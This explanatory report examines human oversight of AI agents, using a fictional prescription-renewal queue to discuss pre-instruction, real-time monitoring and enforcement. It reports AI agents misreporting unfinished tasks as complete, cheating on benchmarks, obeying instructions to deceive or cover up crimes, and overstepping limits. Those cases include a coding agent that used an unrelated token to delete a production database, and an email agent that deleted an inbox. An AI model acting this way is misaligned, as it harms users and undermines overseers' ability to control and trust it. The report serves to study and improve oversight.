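# Pre-instruction and real-time oversight of AI agents that make high-stakes decisions

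## What supervised autonomy means

Supervised autonomy is an arrangement in which an artificial intelligence (AI) agent decides and acts on its own while a named person, the supervisor, sets its terms and can correct or stop it. It matters most for consequential decisions that a person could judge well individually but that are too numerous to judge in the time available, such as prescription renewals or claims for welfare benefits. The supervisor can influence the agent at three stages. Pre-instruction means setting, before the agent starts, its purposes, limits, priorities and reasons to stop. Real-time oversight means approving, watching, redirecting or stopping the agent while it works. After-the-fact review means checking decisions once they have taken effect.

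### Agents, and how far they act alone

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, not only by answering questions. A system that reads a patient's record, checks it against the clinic's rules and sends a prescription renewal to a pharmacy is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only explains how to renew the prescription is not.

Researchers have not agreed on this or any other definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s, and that leading companies still differ. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems whose language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's wording emphasizes completing the task, while Anthropic's emphasizes choosing the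 steps. The choice of steps is harder to oversee, because an agent may choose one that nobody foresaw. Lassiter and Bent also report confusion among users, citing work by Shome and colleagues in which some people misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

An agent's design partly determines how much it does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. It treats autonomy as separate from capability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. The framework has five levels, each named after the user's role.

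- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

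Advice that a person acts on belongs at the operator's end of this scale, and full delegation belongs at the observer's end. Supervised autonomy lies between them. It is closest to the approver role, but the fit is loose because a supervisor can step in without waiting for the agent to ask. That is more like the consultant's power to pause the work and request changes. The observer's off-switch is not enough for supervision, since it can halt the agent but cannot correct it.

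### The renewal queue

The example throughout this report is a fictional clinic network that receives 600 prescription-renewal requests a day. An AI agent decides all of them and gets 1% wrong, and one pharmacist supervises it. These figures, including the error rate, are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The agent can err by renewing a drug that the patient should no longer take or by refusing one that the patient needs. At a 1% error rate, it makes six such errors on an average day, and nothing distinguishes them from the 594 correct decisions. If the pharmacist read every request over an eight-hour shift, each would get 48 seconds, leaving no time for other work. The clinic network is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, and the company that built and supplies the agent is the provider.

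### One label, several arrangements

A clinic manager shopping for "supervised" agents would find that vendors use the word for quite different things.

In some products, supervised autonomy means that the agent waits for a person to review or approve its work. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* describes an agent for handling service requests that an administrator can set to supervised mode, in which it seeks approval from team members before acting, or autonomous mode, in which it works by itself. The supervised mode in ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* likewise pauses an automated workflow until a member of the support staff has reviewed the agent's output. With an agent of this kind, the pharmacist would still decide 600 cases a day, each with a recommendation attached.

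*Human intervention and review*, a help page by Sam B. for the automation product Magical, instead defines "Supervised Autonomy" as immediate action by the agent followed by human review within a set period. The page recommends this for tasks where catching a mistake within 24 hours is soon enough, such as scheduling and reordering supplies. It puts anything that touches patient care in another category, where a person must approve the action first and the run ends if no approval arrives within 30 minutes. By this vendor's guidance, the renewal queue should not run under supervised autonomy. That is a serious objection, and an average error rate does not answer it, because some wrong renewals cause harm in less than a day.

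A third usage emphasizes limits that a person sets beforehand. The news site Forkast gives the example of a trading bot that buys and sells within preset parameters while a human trader watches a dashboard and can intervene. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses "supervised" to mean that people approve a plan or a batch of work, which the AI then carries out without asking about each item. One of its examples is a queue of customer requests.

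In HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, which covers an industrial data platform, an agent sends a "supervised" action to a person for review and waits for a reply. This resembles the Atlassian arrangement, except that the wait is limited. By default, if no one replies within five minutes, the agent goes ahead as though a person had approved. Suppose the renewal agent worked this way and requests arrived evenly over the eight-hour day. A pharmacist who left the desk for half an hour would return to find that the agent had sent about thirty renewals without review. HiveMQ recommends the "supervised" category for reversible actions of medium confidence, and keeps a separate "controlled" category that treats no reply as a refusal.

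Academic vocabulary is no more consistent. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that pair people with agents built on large language models, contrasts delegation with supervision. In delegation, a person gives instructions at the start and the agent follows them, while in supervision, a person evaluates and adjusts the work in real time. By these definitions, a pharmacist who wrote careful rules and then left the agent to apply them would be delegating, not supervising.

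This report defines supervised autonomy more broadly than Zou does and more strictly than most of the vendors do. The agent must decide and act on its own, which rules out a product that holds every action for approval. A named person must set the agent's terms and be able to correct or stop it. That supervisor may reserve some kinds of case for approval and review other decisions afterwards, but someone who can only review decisions afterwards does not qualify as a supervisor. The definition covers who decides and who can intervene, so an arrangement can meet it without being safe or well supervised.

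### In the loop and on the loop

Writers often confuse two older phrases that overlap with this vocabulary. A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot produce a decision without that person's input. A human is "on the loop" when the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. This wording follows *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

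Baum and Laux distinguish the human's roles by cause and effect because the usual scales hide the difference. Automation researchers have long ranked systems on ten levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) summarises the scale as running from level 1, where a human makes and carries out every decision, to level 10, where the computer acts alone and determines whether to inform the human. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these adjacent levels, since silence blocks the action at level 5 and permits it at level 6. HiveMQ's timeout setting offers the same two options. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, "reject" blocks the action and "continue" allows it.

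The pharmacist in the renewal queue is on the loop. If the clinic network required a signature for every opioid renewal, the pharmacist would be in the loop for those renewals and on the loop for all others. Baum and Laux expect such mixtures and give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could intervene.

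Keeping a human "in the loop" is not inherently the stronger safeguard. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) point out that a reviewer who routinely approves every output provides no oversight, and a long run of approval requests encourages this habit.

Baum and Laux also sort on-the-loop oversight by when it happens. A person may watch and intervene as the system runs, review its operations periodically, or set in advance what the system is allowed to do. They count oversight as real-time rather than after-the-fact if the person can still intervene before a decision takes effect, however many hours have passed. If the pharmacist held back the day's renewals and checked them at five o'clock before releasing them, that would be real-time oversight with a delay, but if the pharmacies had already filled them by then, it would be after-the-fact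 review.

The study by Faas and colleagues shows what delayed review can be like for reviewers. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course read logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer used this feedback to update the model only once in that time. The tutors found the work repetitive and remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference.

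### The five functions of a supervisor

The idea of supervising a machine that runs itself is much older than language models, and engineers call it supervisory control. A standard account is *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 workshop of nine experts. It takes the term from the management of people, in which a manager gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The participants were thinking of aircraft, power plants, undersea vehicles and factory robots, though their simplest example is a person in a lift who sees someone coming and presses the button to reopen the doors.

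They divide the supervisor's work into five functions. Three apply to the renewal queue almost unchanged, but monitoring and learning become harder at 600 decisions a day.

| Function | When | In the renewal queue |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before operation | The pharmacist decides what the agent is for, which drugs it may renew and when it should stop |
| Teach | Before operation | The pharmacist turns the plan into instructions and settings |
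| Monitor | During operation | The pharmacist watches the flow of decisions and makes small adjustments |
| Intervene | During operation | The pharmacist overrides a decision, halts the agent or takes over |
| Learn | After operation | The pharmacist studies what happened in order to plan better |

Sheridan and Hennessy call the "teach" function "instructing". In a later essay in *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions, adding the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. The addition suits the renewal queue, where the pharmacist who notices a strange run of refusals still has to find the cause.

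Sheridan and Hennessy describe three feedback loops within and between the supervisor's functions, each running at a different speed. The fastest is within monitoring, where the supervisor observes and adjusts at very short intervals. A slower one leads from intervening back to instructing, because a supervisor who has had to step in usually has new instructions to give. The slowest leads from learning back to planning. The supervisor therefore returns to pre-instruction. For example, a rule that the pharmacist writes on Tuesday because of Monday's errors is both after-the-fact review of Monday's work and pre-instruction for Tuesday's.

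The workshop acknowledged that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. This limit applies with more force now. Because of it, Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the machine to supply only the information a particular decision requires, and to alert the supervisor to conditions that need attention. The supervisor then depends on the machine's own account of its work.

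Sheridan's framework may not fully fit AI agents. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Work Behind Delegation* that it was developed for automation that mostly carried out goals or instructions specified by a person, whereas an AI coding agent has more freedom in how it does the task. They watched 19 experienced developers work with such agents and asked each to draw a diagram of the process. The resulting model has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Review is now a separate stage, and "update assets" means turning guidance that a developer keeps repeating into something reusable. People still supervise before, during and after the task, as in Sheridan's framework, but more of their work is now checking finished output.

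### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is one of the more useful sources on how people actually oversee agents, since most writing on the subject sets out what they ought to do. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 experienced software developers for about an hour each and let them explain in their own terms what overseeing an agent meant. The researchers found four forms of oversight.

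Control in advance covers everything a developer configures before handing over a task, such as standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete. Some participants spent a long time on this setup, while others accepted the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent's operation either way.

Joint planning happens once there is a task but before the agent executes it. The developer and agent draft a plan together, break the work into small pieces and choose one of many possible solutions. Participants put effort into planning so that they would have less to review and repair later. They found it hard to know how much to spell out, since the agent may miss requirements that are obvious to an experienced developer.

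Real-time monitoring was rare. Most participants never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at the logs mostly skimmed them. Participants noticed trouble through rough cues, such as an unusually long run. Two participants found correcting the agent mid-run inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

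Participants discussed reviewing work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. Some read every line of code, but many relied on shortcuts, taking a sound plan as evidence of sound work or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary given the volume of material, but they also saw signs of misplaced trust, especially when developers used an unfamiliar language or library.

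The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the large technology company that employs the researchers, and most of the group had generous budgets and early access to new tools. The categories roughly follow the interviewers' questions about what people did before, during and after the agent's work, although participants separated joint planning from monitoring without prompting. The finding that monitoring is rare needs particular caution because participants gave their agents small, quick tasks, which the researchers suspect is why they saw little need to watch.

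A single prescription renewal is also a small, quick task, but the queue has no natural end at which the pharmacist can inspect the result. Developers can rely on their favourite form of oversight because code that an agent has written can stay on a developer's machine until somebody has looked at it. One participant described checking it before passing it on to the shared project. By the test that Baum and Laux propose, such a check still comes before the decision takes effect. In the renewal queue, by contrast, the agent's decision goes straight to the pharmacy, so by the time a pharmacist reviews it that evening, the patient may already have taken the drug.

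## What a person can settle before the agent starts

Clinics used written instructions to delegate prescription renewals long before AI agents existed. In *Scenario*, a workflow description from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a member of the office staff compares each request with a protocol, then approves it or passes it to a physician. A standing order at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) lets staff renew a drug for a patient who has had a visit in the past 12 months. An overdue patient can still get up to three months' supply, which leaves time to arrange a visit.

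An AI agent can work from instructions written in advance, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, set out what those instructions should contain. They use "anticipatory oversight" to mean pre-instruction together with the later inspection of results that leads to better instructions. They think an agent needs more explicit instructions than a human assistant does. New staff learn an organisation's purposes through training and everyday conversation, and a manager who doubts that someone has understood can ask. An AI agent has not learned those purposes in this way, and talking to it may not change how it behaves. A clinic therefore has to write down purposes that it could leave unstated with its own staff.

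### Why reacting to single actions is not enough

Baum and colleagues argue from an invented example, a secretary agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week it turns down several meetings because the slot is full, the person is unfamiliar or the topic is marginal. Each reason is sound, but the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators. The head of the group regards mentoring as a central duty and would reject this pattern, but could not detect it from any single refusal.

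Drift is a pattern of decisions that the supervisor would reject as a whole, though each looks defensible alone. For example, an agent might forward an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time to a colleague with a plausible reason to see it, until confidential work is circulating far more widely than its owner would allow. A supervisor who reviewed every decision would lose the time the agent was supposed to save, and might well approve each one anyway.

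To explain why, Baum and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio. Proximal reasons bear on a single action, such as braking now, while distal reasons are the plans, values and duties of a role that bear on a whole course of action. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every reason to brake, merge or yield and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. On this view, a system is under human control only if it also "tracks" distal reasons, meaning its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Someone who judges actions one by one is mostly weighing proximal reasons, so the agent needs to be given the distal ones before it starts, in a form it can use.

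Drift could arise in the renewal queue without a single error. Suppose 60 of the 600 daily requests come from a rural clinic with a long wait for blood tests. The agent refuses 30 requests a day because the patient's test is overdue, and 20 of those come from the rural clinic. Rural patients are then 18 times as likely as other patients to go without the drug. All 30 refusals are correct under the network's rule, so none counts among the agent's six daily errors.

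The argument is weaker against review of patterns than against review of single actions. Baum and colleagues call pattern review too coarse, and too late for harms that become visible only afterwards. But a pharmacist who sorted a week's refusals by clinic would see the rural problem immediately, and in the secretary example, reviewing the week reveals the neglected duty. Advance instructions give the reviewer a standard to compare the pattern with and a chance to prevent the first week's harm. Baum and colleagues themselves call anticipatory and reactive oversight complements.

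### Four kinds of instruction

Baum and colleagues call the supervisor's written terms a "normative agenda" and expect it to have four kinds of content, which overlap in practice. Purposes are the aims the agent should pursue, including which has priority when two conflict. Limits of authority define which actions, tools, data and people are within the agent's reach. Considerations are the values and duties it should weigh when specific rules do not decide a case. Conditions for escalation define when it must hand a case to a person, which brings the case under real-time oversight.

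Much of this comes with the job, as a pharmacist's duty of confidentiality does, so a supervisor does not have to invent all of it. Roles also bring conflicts that the supervisor has to resolve in the text, such as one between a duty to the individual patient and an employer's budget.

Utah has written such terms for a real service. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a state pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a physician's involvement. The pilot covers 190 common drugs, excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injectables, and sends uncertain cases to physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that applicants for such pilots usually go through several rounds of revision before signing an agreement. The revisions concern risk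 mitigation, patient eligibility, the boundaries of clinical decisions, emergency escalation and the list of permitted drugs. Most of these are limits of authority or conditions for escalation, and none is clearly a consideration to weigh, perhaps because a regulator can check a drug list far more easily than a judgement.

The instructions below are a short example for the renewal queue. Like the queue, they are invented, and they are not clinical advice. The agent decides every request except those the instructions assign to the pharmacist.

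*Purposes*

1. Keep patients supplied with the medicines they still need, and stop renewals that have become unsafe.
2. When these aims conflict, choose the course that risks less harm to the patient. Speed and cost come last.

*Limits of authority*

3. Renew only drugs on the network's approved list, at the current dose. Do not start, switch or adjust a drug.
4. Never renew an opioid or any other controlled drug. Pass these requests to the pharmacist.
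5. Contact only the patient, the patient's clinic and the pharmacy.

*Considerations*

6. A patient on a long-term drug should have had a visit in the past 12 months, because a visit can reveal changes that the record does not show. If a stable patient is overdue, supply up to three months and ask the clinic to book a visit.
7. Stopping some drugs suddenly, such as those for epilepsy, can do more harm than a late check-up.
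8. An early request can be a sign of misuse, but it can also mean a holiday or a lost packet. Read it together with the patient's history.
9. Patients should not lose treatment because they find it hard to reach a clinic or a laboratory.

*Conditions for escalation*

10. Hand the case to the pharmacist if the patient reports a new symptom or a pregnancy, if the record contradicts itself, or if the considerations above point in different directions and none clearly outweighs the rest.
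11. Alert the pharmacist if one clinic's share of refusals rises well above the others' in any week.
12. Stop all renewals if the patient records or the drug-interaction checker become unavailable.

The considerations include their reasons. An agent that knows why the yearly visit matters has some basis, which the number 12 alone would not give it, for handling a patient who saw a hospital specialist last month but has not visited the clinic for two years.

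### Why a closed list of rules falls short

The yearly visit looks like the easiest item in the set to turn into a fixed rule, though a rule requiring a visit within the past 12 months can block a renewal that a physician would approve. The American Medical Association describes a patient in South Carolina who takes lisinopril every day for high blood pressure and asks for a renewal 14 months after the last visit and laboratory tests. State law allows renewals of such drugs for up to 24 months, and the physician approves another 24 months without requiring a visit.

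The clinic could add an exception for stable patients where the law permits it, and the agent would then renew the prescription. But if the patient is pregnant, the agent should not renew it, because lisinopril can harm a fetus. Each new fact overturns a conclusion that was reasonable without it. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that a reason holds by default until some other fact defeats it, weakens it or creates an exception. Baum and colleagues think that instructions to an agent are inevitably defeasible.

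They go further and adopt, as a working assumption, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a fact which favours an action in one case can count against it in another. For example, a patient's ten uneventful years on a drug are a reason to renew it if it treats blood pressure, but a reason to ask questions if it is a sleeping pill. If reasons generally work this way, no list of rules can be complete. The agent still needs general guidance, such as the duties of a role and an institution's norms, or it would have nothing to follow.

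A programmer might reply that the rules just need more exceptions. Baum and colleagues allow for this, writing that their assumption would be defeated in any domain where repeated revision settled on a stable general text. Prescription renewal is a better candidate than a professor's correspondence, because the drugs form a finite list and much of the relevant information is in standard fields. The UCSF order covers overdue patients with a single exception. Reasons are useful mainly in cases that nobody thought to list.

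They also require more skill from the agent. Baum and colleagues cite work by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy ethical vignettes but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from noisy material. Patient records are noisy too, and the detail that should override a default may be one line in a hospital letter.

Two careful pharmacists might also write different instructions. The lisinopril patient got 24 months' supply in the American Medical Association's example but would get at most three months' supply under the UCSF order. Baum and colleagues expect such disagreement and want writers to mark where they were unsure, so that others can challenge the instructions.

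### Repairing the gaps

Baum and colleagues make oversight a cycle because the first draft of the instructions will have gaps. The supervisor writes the instructions, if possible trying them on simulated cases first, and the agent runs under them. The supervisor then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions before the next run. They call this a spiral, since each round should leave the instructions more detailed and better tested. It is the loop from learning back to planning in Sheridan and Hennessy's account of supervisory control, here centred on a written document.

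The improvement comes from inspection. In the renewal queue, a first draft would probably lack the instruction about patients who struggle to reach a laboratory. The pharmacist might firmly believe in it but not think to write it down until a table showed far more refusals at the rural clinic than at the others. Inspection also reveals cases the instructions didn't settle, where the agent had to choose between two considerations without knowing which mattered more. And it gives the people affected a chance to object, perhaps on grounds the supervisor never considered.

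The cycle can repeat at different intervals. An agent may flag an action for review during a session. The supervisor may check the finished work at the end of a shift, study patterns every month, and rewrite the whole text when the organisation's circumstances change.

The person whose case exposes a gap in the instructions has already been harmed by it. At 20 refusals a day, a pharmacist who checked the rural clinic's figures every fifth working day would find 100 refusals already made. Simulated cases and a trial period can both reduce this harm. Becker's Hospital Review reports that in the Utah pilot, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system handles that class on its own. This test is modest, because an agent that erred in 1% of cases would get through 250 of them without an error about one time in 12, and reading renewals individually is a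 poor way to find drift. Unlike the pilot's review, inspection in the spiral has no end point.

Endless inspection takes time, and Baum and colleagues concede that a supervisor without support will fail at it even if the system is well designed. They also take seriously the objection that the practice could create an illusion of control. A clinic could file its instructions, log its inspections and record its revisions without changing anything the agent does. They reply that the framework makes such an illusion easier to recognise, but admit that it does not protect against it.

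The account also doesn't fully fit the renewal queue. Baum and colleagues consider one person who supervises agents on her own behalf, and exclude deployments in which an institution delegates. But the pharmacist works for a clinic network, whose managers may have already decided much of the text. This difference matters most for who must answer for the results, which the same paper addresses in a separate theory.

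### Three demands on the system

The cycle works only if the agent's software supports it. Baum and colleagues make three demands, which fall largely on the provider.

Articulability means that the supervisor can express the instructions as reasons, with their exceptions and relative weights. The system must preserve this structure, not just accept text, which almost any system can do. Software that reduced the yearly-visit instruction to a yes-or-no field would fail, even if it decided most cases correctly, because the field can't record the purpose of the visit or the facts that outweigh it.

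Inspectability means that a person can compare what the agent did with its instructions. The system has to keep enough of the reasoning behind each decision to show how the decision relates to the instructions, and it has to combine decisions so that drift becomes visible. The inspector must also be able to use these records. Baum and colleagues give the example of a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read, which would fail even if every one were right. For the pharmacist, 600 separate explanations a day would be nearly as useless. A table of refusals by clinic, drug and stated reason, with access to the individual cases, would be more useful.

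Modifiability means that the supervisor can change one consideration and rely on the agent to apply the change before the next inspection. If the pharmacist revises the instruction about overdue tests on Friday and the agent is still using the old version a week later, the next inspection will examine work done under an outdated instruction. A system that needed complete retraining for each revision would fail for the same reason.

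Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent cannot meet these requirements, the deployer should wait to deploy it rather than lower the standard. They suspect that current systems do not meet the requirements in any demanding sense, partly because agents in one test reported unfinished tasks as complete. Their advice to wait is strict, given that it rests on a philosophical argument. The paper does not test an agent that works from reasons against one that works from rules, and it lists as an open question which ways of writing instructions preserve reasons.

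### How the form of an instruction changes what people ask for

One part of that question has experimental evidence. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how the form of an instruction affects the person who gives it. In a standard test of honesty, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported truthfully and 60 cents if reported as all sixes.

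In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the job to a simple program in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Personally | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each of the six outcomes | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of training examples | The set with accurate reports | About 50% |
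| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | The dial stood at "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program used it, and they were about as honest as those who delegated in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had predicted low honesty for the training examples and the dial, because both let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. They did not expect the drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules.

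The honesty figure for the dial needs some care because only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But random turning does not explain the results. It would have put about one in six of the dishonest participants at full profit, whereas *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, puts the share between a third and a half. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

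People usually instruct a modern agent in ordinary language, so the researchers next asked 390 participants to write instructions for a human agent and for a language model. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, close to the result for explicit rules and far from the result for the dial. Outside raters put the share at 40%. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the language model than from the human.

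When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% of responses from the language model GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The humans who refused could have earned a bonus by complying. In a second task, which involved declaring earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, 26% of humans and 61% of machine agents complied with requests to evade the tax fully. Both kinds of agent followed instructions to report honestly in more than 96% of cases.

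Those models are now old, and later ones differ widely. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports tests in which a simulated chief executive told models to help cover up fraud and violent crime. In ten runs each, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, and Grok-4 obeyed half the time. Because a deployer cannot assume that an agent will refuse a bad instruction, the wording of instructions matters more.

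Köbis and colleagues also tried adding three kinds of warning to the dishonest requests: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting the roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put each one either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's message. The prohibition at the end of the message worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only version that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from complying most of the time.

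Explicit wording still matters with current models because they often violate expectations that are left implicit. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult tasks along with an opportunity to cheat, and left the expectation of honest work mostly implicit. The overall rate of cheating was 47% for GPT-6 Astra, 46% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ending the prompt with "Don't cheat!" or with a request that the agent solve the problem itself and submit its own work could cut cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

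A dial is the form of instruction to avoid. A clinic manager with a dial between "caution" and "savings" could raise the number of refusals without writing that patients should go without expensive drugs. Written instructions would have to include that sentence, and the pharmacist or a patient could object to it. The parallel is limited because the participants kept the money themselves, whereas a salaried pharmacist gains nothing from a wrong renewal. A company might gain, however, if it earns a fee for each renewal, as Doctronic does at $4.

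Köbis and colleagues' results count against giving the agent a purpose and nothing else, but they don't favour a closed list of rules over reasons. The study did not test instructions that combined a purpose with limits and considerations, and free text, the nearest thing it tested, did about as well as rules. The results also suggest that absolute limits should be blunt, so the ban on renewing controlled drugs should be a flat prohibition that names what it forbids. The clinic could attach it to each request as well as to the standing instructions. Köbis and colleagues doubt that writing prohibitions for each task is practical on a large scale, but it is easy here because the same sentence works for all 600 requests in the queue.

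## How instructions are enforced, and how they fail

Written instructions need a mechanism that makes the agent follow them. Baum and colleagues describe three, which they regard as complementary. Training makes the model responsive to instructions, structure inside the agent restricts what the model can do, and hard limits outside the agent restrict what other systems will accept from it. The clinic network can enforce the ban on renewing opioids in any of these ways, and the ban's reliability depends on which one it chooses.

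### Three ways to bind an agent

The simplest form is a sentence, such as "Never renew an opioid," in the prompt, the text that the agent's language model receives with each request. The sentence has an effect because the provider has trained the model to follow instructions, which Baum and colleagues call alignment. Training makes compliance likely but does not guarantee it. If 20 of the 600 daily requests are for opioids and the agent obeys the ban 99.5% of the time, it will still renew an opioid about once every ten days. But only training enables the agent to handle the considerations in its instructions, such as weighing the danger of stopping an epilepsy drug against an overdue check-up, which cannot be done with a list.

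The provider can also build the ban into the agent's own software, which Baum and colleagues call internal containment. The tool that sends renewals could reject any drug code on a list of opioids, or a separate program could check each renewal the model proposes before it is sent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has similar rules. According to its documentation, a rule against a whole tool hides that tool from the model, while a narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks particular commands when the model tries them. The Claude Code program enforces these rules, and instructions in the prompt do not change what it allows.

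How much a check guarantees depends on what performs it. Ordinary code that compares drug codes will stop every code on its list, but a second language model that reads the proposal can misjudge it just as the first can. A check also covers only the actions that pass through it. According to an IT guide from the University of Vermont, Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through other programs it starts, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

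Hard limits outside the agent, or external containment, are enforced by systems that the agent has to use but should not be able to change, such as a pharmacy's ordering system or a computer's operating system. They include permissions, spending caps and isolated environments from which the agent cannot reach anything valuable. Each limit has to be specified exactly, as a list, a number or a boundary. In the renewal queue, the pharmacy system would hold a list of controlled drugs and refuse to renew any of them for the agent's account, however the model interpreted its instructions and even if it never received them. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe such boundaries as limits that hold "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

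The pharmacy's list still leaves gaps. It may omit a cough syrup that contains codeine, or the agent may be able to fax a pharmacy outside the system. Refusing a renewal also doesn't send the case to the pharmacist, so a patient could be left waiting for a decision that nobody is making. The clinic therefore needs the list to block the renewal and the sentence to direct the request to the pharmacist.

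### When the instruction is incomplete

Baum and colleagues identify four ways oversight by advance instruction can fail. The instruction may be incomplete, it may not reach the model, the agent may not follow it, or nobody may inspect the result. They attribute incomplete instructions and careless inspection to the supervisor, and the other two failures to the provider. Real incidents often involve several of these failures at once.

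One such incident happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates it to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test version of the system when it found a login credential that did not match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It took an access token from an unrelated file and sent a single command. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups on the same volume. The next morning, rental businesses had customers arriving and no record of their bookings.

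The agent's rules banned guessing, and also banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane considers the rules broken, and the agent plainly broke the ban on guessing. But git is a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, which the second ban, read literally, did not cover. The agent would have had to infer, as most human engineers would, that a rule against discarding code also applies to discarding customers' bookings.

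PocketOS also relied on a permission limit that did not exist. It had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane did not know that the token could also delete volumes. Crane blames Railway, writing that all its tokens had full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

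Railway later recovered the data. It had always delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions made through its programming interface had taken effect immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now delays both by 48 hours.

### When the instruction is lost

Even a complete instruction may be unavailable to the model when it is needed. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it.

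In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began rapidly deleting the inbox, according to a post by Yue quoted in Fortune (2026). In an explanation quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Yue writes that the arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

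Compaction seems especially likely to drop prohibitions. In records of real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Yet forcing compaction barely changed scores on standard tasks in models with very large text limits, so a provider that tested only whether its agent finished the work would miss the dropped instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which gives an example very like Yue's, offers a partial remedy, a program that extracts the user's constraints and stores them separately from the summary.

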